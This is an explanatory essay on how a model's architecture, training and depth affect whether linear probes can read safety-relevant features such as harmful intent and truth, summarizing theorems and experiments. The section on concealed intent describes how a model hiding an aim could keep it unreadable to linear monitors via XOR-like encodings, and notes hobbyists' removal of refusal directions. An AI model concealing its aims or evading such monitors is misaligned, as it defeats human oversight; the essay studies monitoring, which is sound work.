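# How a model's architecture affects whether linear probes can read safety-relevant features

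## What a linear probe reads, and from which part of a model

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers as input and predicts a property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. Researchers first built probes to study what neural networks learn. Several AI developers now also use them to monitor for misuse, which takes little extra compute because the language model has already computed the numbers the probe needs.

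A linear probe works only where a flat boundary separates texts that have the property from texts that lack it. Whether such a boundary exists depends on the model's training and data, and perhaps on its architecture, the fixed plan of operations that turns input into output. How much architecture matters has practical importance because developers have begun to move from the standard transformer to other designs.

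### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a list of d numbers, where d is usually in the thousands (5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta). A feature is any property of the input that can take a numerical value. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the text alone, so "this text is about dogs" is a feature whether or not any model represents it. Safety-relevant features are the ones that people monitoring a model would want to detect, such as harmful intent, deception, and the truth of a statement.

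A linear probe gives an activation x the score

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. It raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. All activations with the same score lie on a flat surface at right angles to w, which is why researchers speak of the "direction" of a feature. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted such classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. They trained the probes separately, so that the measurement could not change the network.

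Two common ways to find w are logistic regression and the difference in means. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the correct labels get as much probability as possible. The difference in means is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples, w = μ₊ − μ₋, and needs no such fitting.

The vector that a feature adds to an activation can be quite different from the probe weights that best detect it. Suppose that "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe for "cat" with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 1 to a text about cats, but also to a happy text without cats. The weights (1, −1) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so they detect "cat" without interference from "happy", although they no longer point along the vector that "cat" adds. Garg and colleagues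 therefore distinguish a feature's representation vector from its probe vector. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression tilts the probe's weights to cancel interference from other features, while the difference in means stays closer to the vector that the feature itself adds.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

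AUROC = Pr( s(x₊) > s(x₋) )

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If two harmful prompts score 5 and 3, and three harmless ones score 4, 1 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers ranking to accuracy because ranking needs no threshold, and no threshold carries over from one kind of probe to another, or from training data to new data.

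A working monitor does need a threshold, though, and it should rarely flag harmless prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows that a classifier with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts at such a threshold. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the paper's test prompts but caught only 30% of the harmful ones when it flagged 1% of the harmless ones. At the same false positive rate, the paper's linear probes, averaged over 12 small models, caught 71% using the difference in means and 80% using a direction tuned for ranking, although their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.975 and 0.982.

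### Present, readable, used

When a probe succeeds, people may be tempted to make three claims. The first is that the information is present, meaning that some function of the activation, however complicated, recovers the feature. A stronger claim is that the feature is linearly readable, meaning that a linear probe recovers it on examples it wasn't trained on. The third is that the model uses the feature, meaning that changing it in the activation changes the output.

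Alain and Bengio use a photograph of a savannah that may contain a lion to illustrate the difference between information being present and being readable. The pixels already contain the information needed to tell whether there is a lion. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no later layer can contain more information about the lion than the pixels do. Yet when they probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the object in the picture, the error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The error fell because the later layers made the existing information easier for the probe to read.

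Two bits are enough to show how this happens. Let an activation have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Do the bits differ? | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 |

The weights (1, 0) read the first bit and (0, 1) the second, but no weights read whether the bits differ (XOR). If a probe could do this, it would give positive scores to the two "yes" rows and negative scores to the two "no" rows. The "yes" scores, w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b, add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The "no" scores, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative. Since b can't be both, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four rows correctly.

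If a layer appends the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate, a probe with weights (0, 0, −1) reads the answer perfectly. The layer adds no information, since the first two coordinates determine the product, but it makes the feature linearly readable. Two artificial neurons are enough to compute the product, because for these four points x₁x₂ equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, and two neurons can compute an absolute value. A commenter on the blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* observed that any placement of the four points in a plane leaves at least two of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two bits unreadable. With the product as a third coordinate, all 16 are readable.

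The post looked for this effect in LLaMA-2-13B, using statements about the locations of cities. Half were negated with "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A language model has no obvious need to represent whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears, but linear probes at layer 14 read this feature almost perfectly. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes still read each of the two features separately but did no better than 75% on the combination, the score for getting three of the four cases right. Training had evidently produced something like the extra coordinate. It is unclear how general this is, since a commenter who tried a similar test on another model reported, with low confidence, at most 75%.

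Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish the "formation" of a representation, which probes can establish, from its "use", which takes an intervention to show. Marks and Tegmark intervened on LLaMA-2-13B by adding a "truth" direction to its activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as on a true statement. Directions fitted to statements about cities moved the answer by 0.13 with logistic regression and 0.77 with the difference in means, although the two kinds of probe had classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two scores were close, at 0.55 and 0.58.

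Probes can also still read a feature after the behaviour it would be expected to drive has been removed. Llorente-Saguer probed "abliterated" models, whose weights hobbyists had edited to remove the direction behind refusals. Harmful intent remained as readable as in the unedited versions, to within 0.003 AUROC. This is useful for monitoring, which requires a readable feature but not proof that the model acts on it.

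### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token. This vector becomes the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. In most current models, a layer processes the stream in the following order.

1. **Normalization.** The layer makes a rescaled copy of the stream. RMSNorm, a common version, divides x by its root-mean-square size, √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates first. Apart from a tiny safety constant, (1, 2) and (10, 20) come out the same.
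2. **Attention.** From each normalized vector, linear maps produce a query q, a key k and a value v. For token t, the model compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the products q·k/√m (m is the length of a key) into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Several such "heads" run in parallel, and a final linear map combines their results. Only this step moves information between tokens.
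3. **Addition.** The layer adds the attention output to the residual stream. The shortcut that carries the old stream past the computation is the residual connection.
4. **Feed-forward network.** After a second normalization, each token's vector n goes on its own through W₂φ(W₁n + c₁) + c₂, where φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer adds this result to the stream as well.

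A product like x₁x₂ can easily arise in the feed-forward network. In an example from Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the network's first matrix tests whether "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, and the second outputs "plays basketball". This output is added to the network's input, so the residual stream contains both the name and the new fact.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and applies the unembedding, a linear map that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Each score is the dot product of the activation with a vector for that word, so the unembedding is in effect a large set of linear probes, trained together with the model, that each predict whether a particular word comes next. Alain and Bengio point out that training directly pushes for linear separability only at this end of a network. Any linear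 separability in earlier layers is a by-product of that training.

A probe can attach at any of these points:

| Where the probe attaches | What the vector holds |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, between layers | The token's starting vector plus every output so far |
| After a normalization | The same stream at standard size, as the next step receives it |
| Attention output, before the addition | What the layer has collected from this and earlier tokens |
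| Hidden units of the feed-forward network | A usually wider vector, just after the nonlinear step |
| Feed-forward output, before the addition | What the network is about to write into the stream |
| After the final normalization | The vector that the unembedding reads |

Linear probes most often read the residual stream between layers, as Llorente-Saguer's did. The choice of token also matters. In four chat models, he fitted one direction to the last token of the formatted prompt and another to the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's content tokens. Each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.99, but the two were roughly 73 degrees apart. A description of a model's harm direction should therefore include where it was measured.

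### State-space and mixture-of-experts layers

A state-space layer replaces attention with a running summary. At token t it updates a state h by the rule h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t, where u_t is the layer's input for that token, and outputs y_t = C_t h_t. In Mamba, the best-known design, these matrices depend on the current input, so the layer can retain information from some tokens and let information from others decay. Because the state has a fixed size, the layer can use only what remains in h at the ten-thousandth token, while a transformer can still attend to all ten thousand stored keys. Mamba also keeps a residual stream and adds each layer's output to it, so a standard probe can read that stream as it would in a transformer. The state is a new place to attach a probe, and it may hold a feature that C_t does not pass on to the output at that token. Hybrid models mix state-space layers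 with attention layers.

A mixture-of-experts layer usually keeps attention unchanged and replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts. For each token, a small linear map called the router scores the experts. Only the few with the highest scores run, for example eight out of 128, and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. Two tokens with almost identical activations can go to different experts, so the layer's output can change abruptly where an ordinary feed-forward network's would change gradually. A probe can read the residual stream at every token, but it can read an expert's hidden units only at the tokens the router sends to that expert. A probe can also use the router's scores as input, since they are a linear readout of the activation.

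### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why a flat boundary works is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a feature as a direction in activation space and adds more of that direction the more strongly the feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularized the idea, stresses that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. It also offers a reason for models to work this way. The next layer begins with a linear map, so a single neuron can pick out a feature that lies along a direction without an extra decoding step.

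The hypothesis has a weak form, that many features are directions, and a strong form, that all are. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form, including a recurrent network that stored a token's position in concentric shells and transformers that placed the days of the week on a circle. Whether the circles count as counterexamples is disputed, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such shapes can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional and linear.

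The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "many" features. Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general claim with specific ones that state the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. They also warn that support from one model does not automatically carry over to another with different training data or a different architecture. This matters for monitoring because developers would like to reuse evidence from earlier models on new ones.

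Their survey describes a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, where probe accuracy depended heavily on how the feature was defined. Linear probes for whether a stone was "black" or "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth layer. The first probes did poorly because they targeted colour instead of the closely related feature of ownership. As in the two-bit example, colour is an XOR-like combination of ownership and turn, since a stone is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's.

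Linear probes may not be able to read every feature that a model represents as a direction, because many features may share a small number of dimensions and interfere with each other. Garg and colleagues prove how large the gap can be between representing features as directions and making them readable by linear probes.

### Why accuracy needs controls

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe's own capacity to learn rather than from what the model represents. In d dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position. The XOR experiment trained probes with 5,120 weights on 2,400 statements, so perfect accuracy on the training set would not have been evidence that the model represented the feature. Evidence from a probe must at least include its accuracy on examples it was not trained on.

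Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter test. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probes to predict those tags. A probe can learn random tags only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on random tags.

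| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On real tags alone, the three look the same. The control also reversed a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Ranking layers or architectures by raw probe accuracy can mislead in the same way.

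This control suits properties of single words. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that applying it to whole sentences is less clear, and harmful intent is usually a property of a whole prompt. A simpler alternative is to shuffle the labels among the examples and train again, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did ten times, averaging the results. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still beats chance on fresh prompts, there is a leak somewhere in the test.

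Shuffling cannot detect a shortcut that actually correlates with the label. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful training prompt ended in a full stop and almost no harmless one did, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. After he removed the punctuation, AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.98 on prompt collections not used in fitting. Marks and Tegmark faced a subtler shortcut. Among plain statements about cities, truth correlates with the probability of the text at 0.85, but among negated statements the correlation is −0.63. A probe that had learned to detect probable text would therefore appear to detect truth on the plain statements but fail on the negated ones. To check for this, they trained probes on deliberately probable and improbable text, and these probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the correlation is negative.

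When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe is the natural comparison. If the nonlinear probe succeeds on fresh data and its selectivity remains high, the information is present in a form that a flat boundary cannot separate, as in the first two columns of the two-bit table. If both probes fail, the feature may be missing or the labels may be poor.

Comparing architectures also requires controlling for training data. Models with different architectures are usually trained on different data, so a difference in their probe results may have nothing to do with architecture. Belinkov cites earlier researchers who accepted that their conclusions held only for the trained models they had probed. He writes that the better experiment would train different architectures on the same data.

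## What has been proved about architecture and linear codes

Mathematical proofs can avoid this problem because they start from a model's operations, not from a comparison of trained models. Several groups have tried to prove why language models have linear codes, meaning arrangements of activations from which a linear probe can read a feature, but they disagree about the cause. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) attributes linear codes to the transformer architecture. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to next-token prediction and to gradient descent, the procedure that improves a model's weights in many small steps. If the architecture is responsible, a developer who changes it may lose the codes that probes rely on, whereas codes that result from training should survive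 as long as the training method stays the same.

### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

Some parts of a transformer take in information only through a linear map. The unembedding is one. Another is the path through an attention head called the OV circuit, which multiplies an activation by a value matrix W_V and then by an output matrix W_O. Saurez and colleagues call such parts linear interfaces. Their theorem concerns features that pass through one, and it rests on four assumptions:

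1. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream.
2. The OV circuits and the unembedding act on the residual stream as linear maps.
3. The model uses the same weights at every token position.
4. A linear map turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token.

The paper considers these true of GPT-2, LLaMA and similar models, though other researchers object that the residual stream is not really linear.

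A context c is a text together with a position in it, and h(c) is the activation at that position. A feature f gives every context a value, such as "about France" or "not about France". The paper calls a feature *communicable* if it meets two conditions. At least two different contexts must share a value, as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do. Some weighted sum of the interface's outputs must also depend on nothing but the feature's value:

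φ·(W h(c)) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here W is the interface's matrix, φ is a list of weights, and g is any function that turns feature values into numbers. The theorem is that every communicable feature has a subspace (a line, plane or larger flat space through the origin) that is the same in every context and contains the part of each activation relevant to the feature. The proof has three steps.

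1. Set w = Wᵀφ. The left side of the equation becomes w·h(c), so a single dot product reads the feature.
2. Take two contexts in which the feature has the same value. Their outputs are equal, so w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0. The two activations may differ in any direction at right angles to w, but they must agree along w.
3. Split each activation into a part that produces the output and a remainder at right angles to w. The parts that produce the output, taken over all contexts, span the subspace. It depends on the feature and the model's weights, but not on any one context.

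The paper treats the split in step 3 as unique, but it is unique only if the part that produces the output lies along w. With that repair, the subspace is simply the line through w, and the theorem adds very little to the definition of "communicable". The definition already requires fixed weights w whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value, and for a yes-or-no feature that is a perfect linear probe. (The function g must also give different values different numbers. As written, setting both φ and g to zero would make every feature with a repeated value communicable.)

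Requiring w to come from the interface rules out few choices of w at the output. A typical unembedding has about 50,000 rows in about 4,000 dimensions. If those rows span all the dimensions, every possible w is a weighted sum of them, and "communicable" means the same as "linearly readable". An OV circuit is more restrictive, since one head usually reads only a small part of the activation.

The proof never uses the first assumption. It therefore gives no reason to think that removing residual connections would destroy linear codes.

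Normalization sits between the residual stream and both kinds of interface. Saurez and colleagues prove that LayerNorm turns a fixed feature direction into another fixed direction, unless the original was parallel to (1, 1, …, 1). But it also divides the feature's strength by the size of the whole activation, which varies between contexts. A strength of 3 in an activation of size 6 becomes 0.5, while a strength of 1 in an activation of size 1 stays at 1, so normalization can reverse the order in which a probe ranks two contexts. Normalization can also help, and in another theorem it makes true statements separable from false ones.

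The paper also argues that the output layer pushes a model towards shared feature directions. There are far more words than dimensions, so words cannot all have their own directions. "Cat" can be partly "mammal" and "France" partly "European". The "mammal" and "European" features seldom interfere because they rarely matter in the same context. This argument is about which code would be best, so it works only if training finds that code.

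### Would the theorem cover concealed intent?

Suppose a model answers a question helpfully while pursuing an aim that the answer does not reveal. The theorem applies to that aim only if some weighted sum of the values read by a linear interface reveals the aim.

The two-bit XOR example shows how this could fail. Suppose an activation contains two bits, and the model is concealing something exactly when they differ. Attention heads can copy both bits to later tokens through their linear OV circuits, and a later feed-forward network can compute whether they differ and change what the model does. All four assumptions hold, but no linear probe can read the concealment before that feed-forward network, while one attached after it can read it perfectly. The theorem is compatible with both results because the concealment isn't communicable at the earlier layers.

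Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are another gap. These weights depend on the product of a query and a key, so a feature that affects only where a head attends need not have a linear code. Even when an OV circuit carries a feature from earlier tokens to a later one, it changes the feature's direction from d to W_O W_V d, so a probe fitted at the earlier tokens may miss the feature at the later one.

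*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of models that give the same next-token probabilities as each other for every text. These probabilities depend only on dot products between the final activation and the differences between word vectors, so some components of the activation may not affect them. The paper proves that the components that do affect them must match across the two models, up to an invertible linear map. The remaining components can differ in any way. For example, if the word vectors differ in only two of three coordinates, the third could hold a clear record of whether the model is hiding something, a scrambled record or no record, and the outputs would be the same. With a large vocabulary, every component of the final activation may affect the probabilities, but the theorem does not extend to earlier layers, where people usually attach probes.

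In Marconato and colleagues' definition, a linear probe reads the activation for a text and predicts how the model would reply if a question followed, such as "Is the text written in English?". Under certain conditions, if one model allows such a probe, so does every model with the same output probabilities. For concealed intent, the question would be "Are you hiding something?". A model that conceals its aim would answer "no", so an accurate probe would also predict "no".

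*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) provides some evidence on how often models use information that the unembedding cannot read. It examined function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task when researchers add them to its activations, in six models on 12 tasks, for 72 cases in all. The unembedding, applied directly to the activations, could read the relevant information in 61 cases. Correcting the scale and offset of each coordinate added one case, and a two-layer nonlinear probe added five. None of the decoders worked in the remaining five.

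These counts use a control for memorization similar to the one described earlier. The nonlinear probe ranked the correct object colour among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but it did as well or better on control labels, so the paper did not count this as a success. A linear probe might still succeed in the 11 cases where the unembedding failed, because a probe is fitted to the feature and could find a direction that the unembedding's fixed weights miss.

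### An experiment with a nonlinear output layer

Saurez and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the unembedding, the linear interface at the output, with a small nonlinear network. They trained a two-layer transformer with this change on division modulo 97, where 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is one more than 97. They also trained a linear probe to give the same answers from the same activations, without influencing the model.

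The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while the linear probe reached only about 20% (chance is about 1%). But in some runs with different random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in exactly those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

A linear classifier can read a number encoded as a position on a circle, even though a circle is not a single direction. If a model represents the number k as the point (cos(2πk/97), sin(2πk/97)), the classifier can use the 97 possible points as its weight vectors, one for each possible answer. The score for answer j is then cos(2π(j − k)/97), which is highest when j equals k.

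A model can solve a task with a code that a linear probe mostly can't read, provided that no linear part of the model has to read it. The paper takes its comparison with ordinary models from earlier research, in which transformers with linear outputs learned circular codes. Part of the result for those transformers is guaranteed, because a linear output layer is itself a set of linear probes exactly as accurate as the model. The experiment's main contribution is to show that linear probes can be less accurate than the model when the output layer isn't linear. State-space and mixture-of-experts language models normally have linear output layers too, so switching to one of them would not remove the guarantee.

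### Linear codes from training

Jiang and colleagues analyze a mathematical model of next-word prediction that has no attention, normalization or layers. In it, a context fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, while each possible next word corresponds to a yes or no for every concept. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen". A lookup table gives each context d a vector f(d) and each word c a vector g(c), and the probability that c comes next is proportional to exp(f(d)·g(c)).

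Their simpler result concerns concepts whose odds do not depend on the rest of the context. The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are f(d)·(g(king) − g(queen)). Suppose the model gives the same odds for every pair of words that differ only in gender, in every context that leaves gender open. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with each of those context vectors. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space those vectors span, so they are parallel within that space.

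Real language is rarely so regular, so the paper's main theorem relies on gradient descent. A context that fixes gender as male should give "queen" a probability of zero. Since an exponential never reaches zero, training keeps increasing the dot product that separates "king" from "queen". Earlier research had shown that gradient descent on a loss of this form turns the difference vector towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. The two kinds of context are the same for all pairs of words that differ in gender, so their difference vectors all turn towards the same direction and the cosine of the angle between them tends to 1. The proof holds the context vectors fixed. If they are trained as well, and the vectors start with equal lengths and at right angles, the context vectors also line up with the word differences.

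In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1. The evidence from a real model, LLaMA-2-7B, is weaker. The difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned best with related word differences, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". Their proof supports this for everything beneath the output layer, but it assumes that the output layer is linear, in the form of the dot product f(d)·g(c). Saurez and colleagues replaced this layer with a nonlinear one to test the architectural explanation against the training-based one, but a nonlinear output layer violates the assumptions of both.

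### What would tell the two explanations apart

Changing the layers beneath the output would not settle the matter either, at least for the last activation. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that these layers make no difference there if two models always give the same scores. Let the models have final activations h and h′ of the same dimension, and unembeddings U and U′. Equal scores mean that U′h′ = Uh. If the columns of U′ are linearly independent, this equation has the solution

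h′ = (U′ᵀU′)⁻¹U′ᵀU h

so one activation is a fixed linear function of the other. Any linear probe on one model then has a counterpart on the other that gives every text the same score. A state-space model and a transformer with identical outputs would be equally easy to probe at this point. When the scores agree only approximately, so does the match between activations.

A better experiment would keep the unembedding and the training method but add a nonlinear step to the OV circuits. If linear codes in the middle layers then became rarer, that would support the architectural explanation. Researchers could also keep the architecture and change the loss or the training procedure. Under Jiang and colleagues' theory, the difference vectors might then no longer become parallel, but Saurez and colleagues would still expect a fixed direction for anything that a linear interface reads. Such an experiment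 should measure the angles between difference vectors as well as probe accuracy, because a probe can be accurate even when those vectors are far from parallel.

Some observations count against architecture as a sufficient cause. Saurez and colleagues predicted that the activation for a word such as "mammal" would itself provide the direction for detecting mammals. They tested this without fitting any probe and reported results from the best attention head for each task. Guessing among six classes would be correct 17% of the time. In LLaMA3-8B, the method classified 84% of animals and 52% of emotional sentences correctly. In GPT-2 Small, which fits the same four assumptions, it classified 25% and 17% correctly. GPT-2 Small's output identified the emotion 50% of the time, so the model had some of the information, but not along the predicted direction in any single head.

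Training data also matter. Lee and colleagues describe research on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that tested whether a linear map could turn a subject's activation into that of a related object. The map worked for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The architecture and training objective were the same for both kinds of pair, so neither alone can explain the difference.

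Lee and colleagues point out that theorems like Jiang's cover only the last layer, whereas probes tend to work best in middle layers. They list why probes work best there as an open problem.

If a code is not linear, the next simplest probe is quadratic. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates, which is largely arbitrary in the residual stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), no operation in the residual stream acts on coordinates individually, whereas the nonlinear function in a feed-forward network acts on each hidden unit separately. The only small families of probes that meet this requirement are polynomials up to a fixed degree, starting with linear functions. A quadratic probe can compute the product x₁x₂, which lets it read an XOR. Lee and Kondor found that a simple quadratic probe raised AUROC by 0.17 to 0.20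 over a linear one on a task that required comparing two tokens, across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models.

### Width and interference

A model's size sets some limits that training cannot change. Garg and colleagues assume that every feature is a direction and ask how wide an activation must be for decoders to recover all m features when at most k are active at once. For nonlinear decoders, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Linear probes need a width of at least the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and a width proportional to k² log m is enough for them. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the width that nonlinear decoders need, but roughly quadruples it for linear probes.

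The square comes from interference between features. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.014 when d is 5,120. If ten other features are active and all push a probe's score the same way, they change it by about 0.14, compared with 1 for the feature itself. A hundred could change it by 1.4, more than the feature itself does. To keep the interference from k features below a fixed limit, √d must grow in proportion to k, so d must grow in proportion to k². The harder part of the proof shows that no choice of feature directions and probe weights can do much better. The same lower bound applies to yes-or-no classification.

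Safety probing is easier than this, because a probe needs to read only one feature, and only in texts that actually occur. In most of those texts, some of the interference will cancel out. The total number of features, m, matters much less than the number active at once, because m enters only through a logarithm. Long, complicated prompts may therefore be harder for linear probes than a large number of concepts.

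### Exact solutions for depth

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how depth changes a code in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs vary in two yes-or-no concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), which give four classes. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from that for red squares gives a shape direction among red objects, u_red. The same subtraction among blue objects gives u_blue. The "abstraction" score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

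α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|)

A score of 1 means the same shape direction works for both colours, and a score of 0 means the two directions are at right angles.

A linear probe can read shape even when α is 0. Let x₁ stand for shape and x₂ for colour, and let the activation be (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), as in the two-bit example. The weights (1, 0, 0) read shape perfectly, but u_red is (2, 0, 2) and u_blue is (2, 0, −2), so α is 0. A difference-in-means probe fitted only to red objects would have the weights (2, 0, 2), which give every blue object a score of 0, whatever its shape. A harm probe fitted only to English prompts could fail on Spanish ones in the same way.

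If the probe's scores on blue objects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probe fitted to red objects misclassifies a fraction of about

Φ(−α |u_blue| / 2σ)

of them, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The product term is what lowers the score. Suppose that each class average is m + x₁a + x₂b + x₁x₂e, where the vectors a, b and e are at right angles. Then u_red = 2(a + e) and u_blue = 2(a − e), so

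α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = |e|²/|a|²

The ratio ν compares the strength of the shape–colour product with the strength of shape itself.

Yang and colleagues calculated how ν changes during the training of linear networks, which are stacks of matrices without nonlinear steps. Such a network computes a single linear map at any depth, so depth cannot give it new functions, and any effect of depth on the code must come from training. They used squared error and assumed that the output weights always fit the current activations as well as possible, that the data are symmetric between the two values of each concept, and that the layers grow in step.

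Write ν_x for the ratio in the raw inputs and ν_y for the ratio in the training targets. With one hidden layer, training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If the product term is absent from either the inputs or the targets, α ends at 1, which agrees with the perfectly parallel directions that Jiang and colleagues derived. Otherwise α stays below 1.

For L hidden layers, the score in the last one is

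arctanh α_L = (1/(L + 1)) arctanh α_x + (L/(L + 1)) arctanh α_y

where α_x and α_y are the scores of the inputs and targets. Since arctanh α = −½ ln ν, the formula is easier to use as ν_L = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1)). The deeper the network, the more its final code resembles the targets and the less it resembles the inputs. Within a network, the ratio at layer ℓ is ν_x^(1−ℓ/L) · ν_L^(ℓ/L).

In a numerical example, ν_x = 1, so the inputs have α = 0, and ν_y = 1/16, so the targets have α = 0.88. In a network with one hidden layer, that layer has ν = 1/4 and α = 0.60. With three hidden layers, the last has ν = 1/8 and α = 0.78, and with seven, the last has α = 0.84. The table shows the network with three hidden layers, from input to output. Its last column assumes that |u_blue|/2σ is 2 throughout.

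| Place in the network | ν | α | Errors on blue, probe fitted to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Layer 1 | 1/2 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Layer 2 | 1/4 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Layer 3 | 1/8 | 0.78 | 6% |

Depth helps here because the targets have a cleaner code than the inputs. If the two values of ν are swapped, the score falls from 0.88 at the inputs to 0.60 with one hidden layer and 0.33 with three. Labels chosen by people tend to be clean, but Yang and colleagues note that next-token targets can be noisy, because each is sampled from many possible words. The law therefore does not imply that a deeper language model is always easier to probe.

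The starting weights also affect how α changes during training. When the targets and inputs are clean enough on balance (ν_xν_y below 1) and α starts below its final level, it first rises above that level and then falls back. If the starting weights are very small, α comes close to 1 and stays there for a time that grows with the logarithm of 1/κ, where κ is the starting scale. Two models with the same architecture and data could therefore differ in how well their probes transfer because their starting weights were different.

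Small image networks with residual connections and nonlinear layers behaved as the linear theory predicts. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, deeper networks had higher final scores, and the score also increased from layer to layer within an eight-layer network.

### What nonlinear steps change

For nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues have proofs only for a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. They compare the score just before the nonlinear function with the score just after it, and find that

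α_after = A · α_before, with A between 0 and 1

for leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a constant ω, and becomes ordinary ReLU when ω is 0) and for the S-shaped error function. Neither function can bring the shape directions for the two colours closer together, and both usually push them further apart. This is the cost of an ability that linear networks lack. The product term that makes an XOR readable also makes a shape probe fitted to one colour less reliable on the other.

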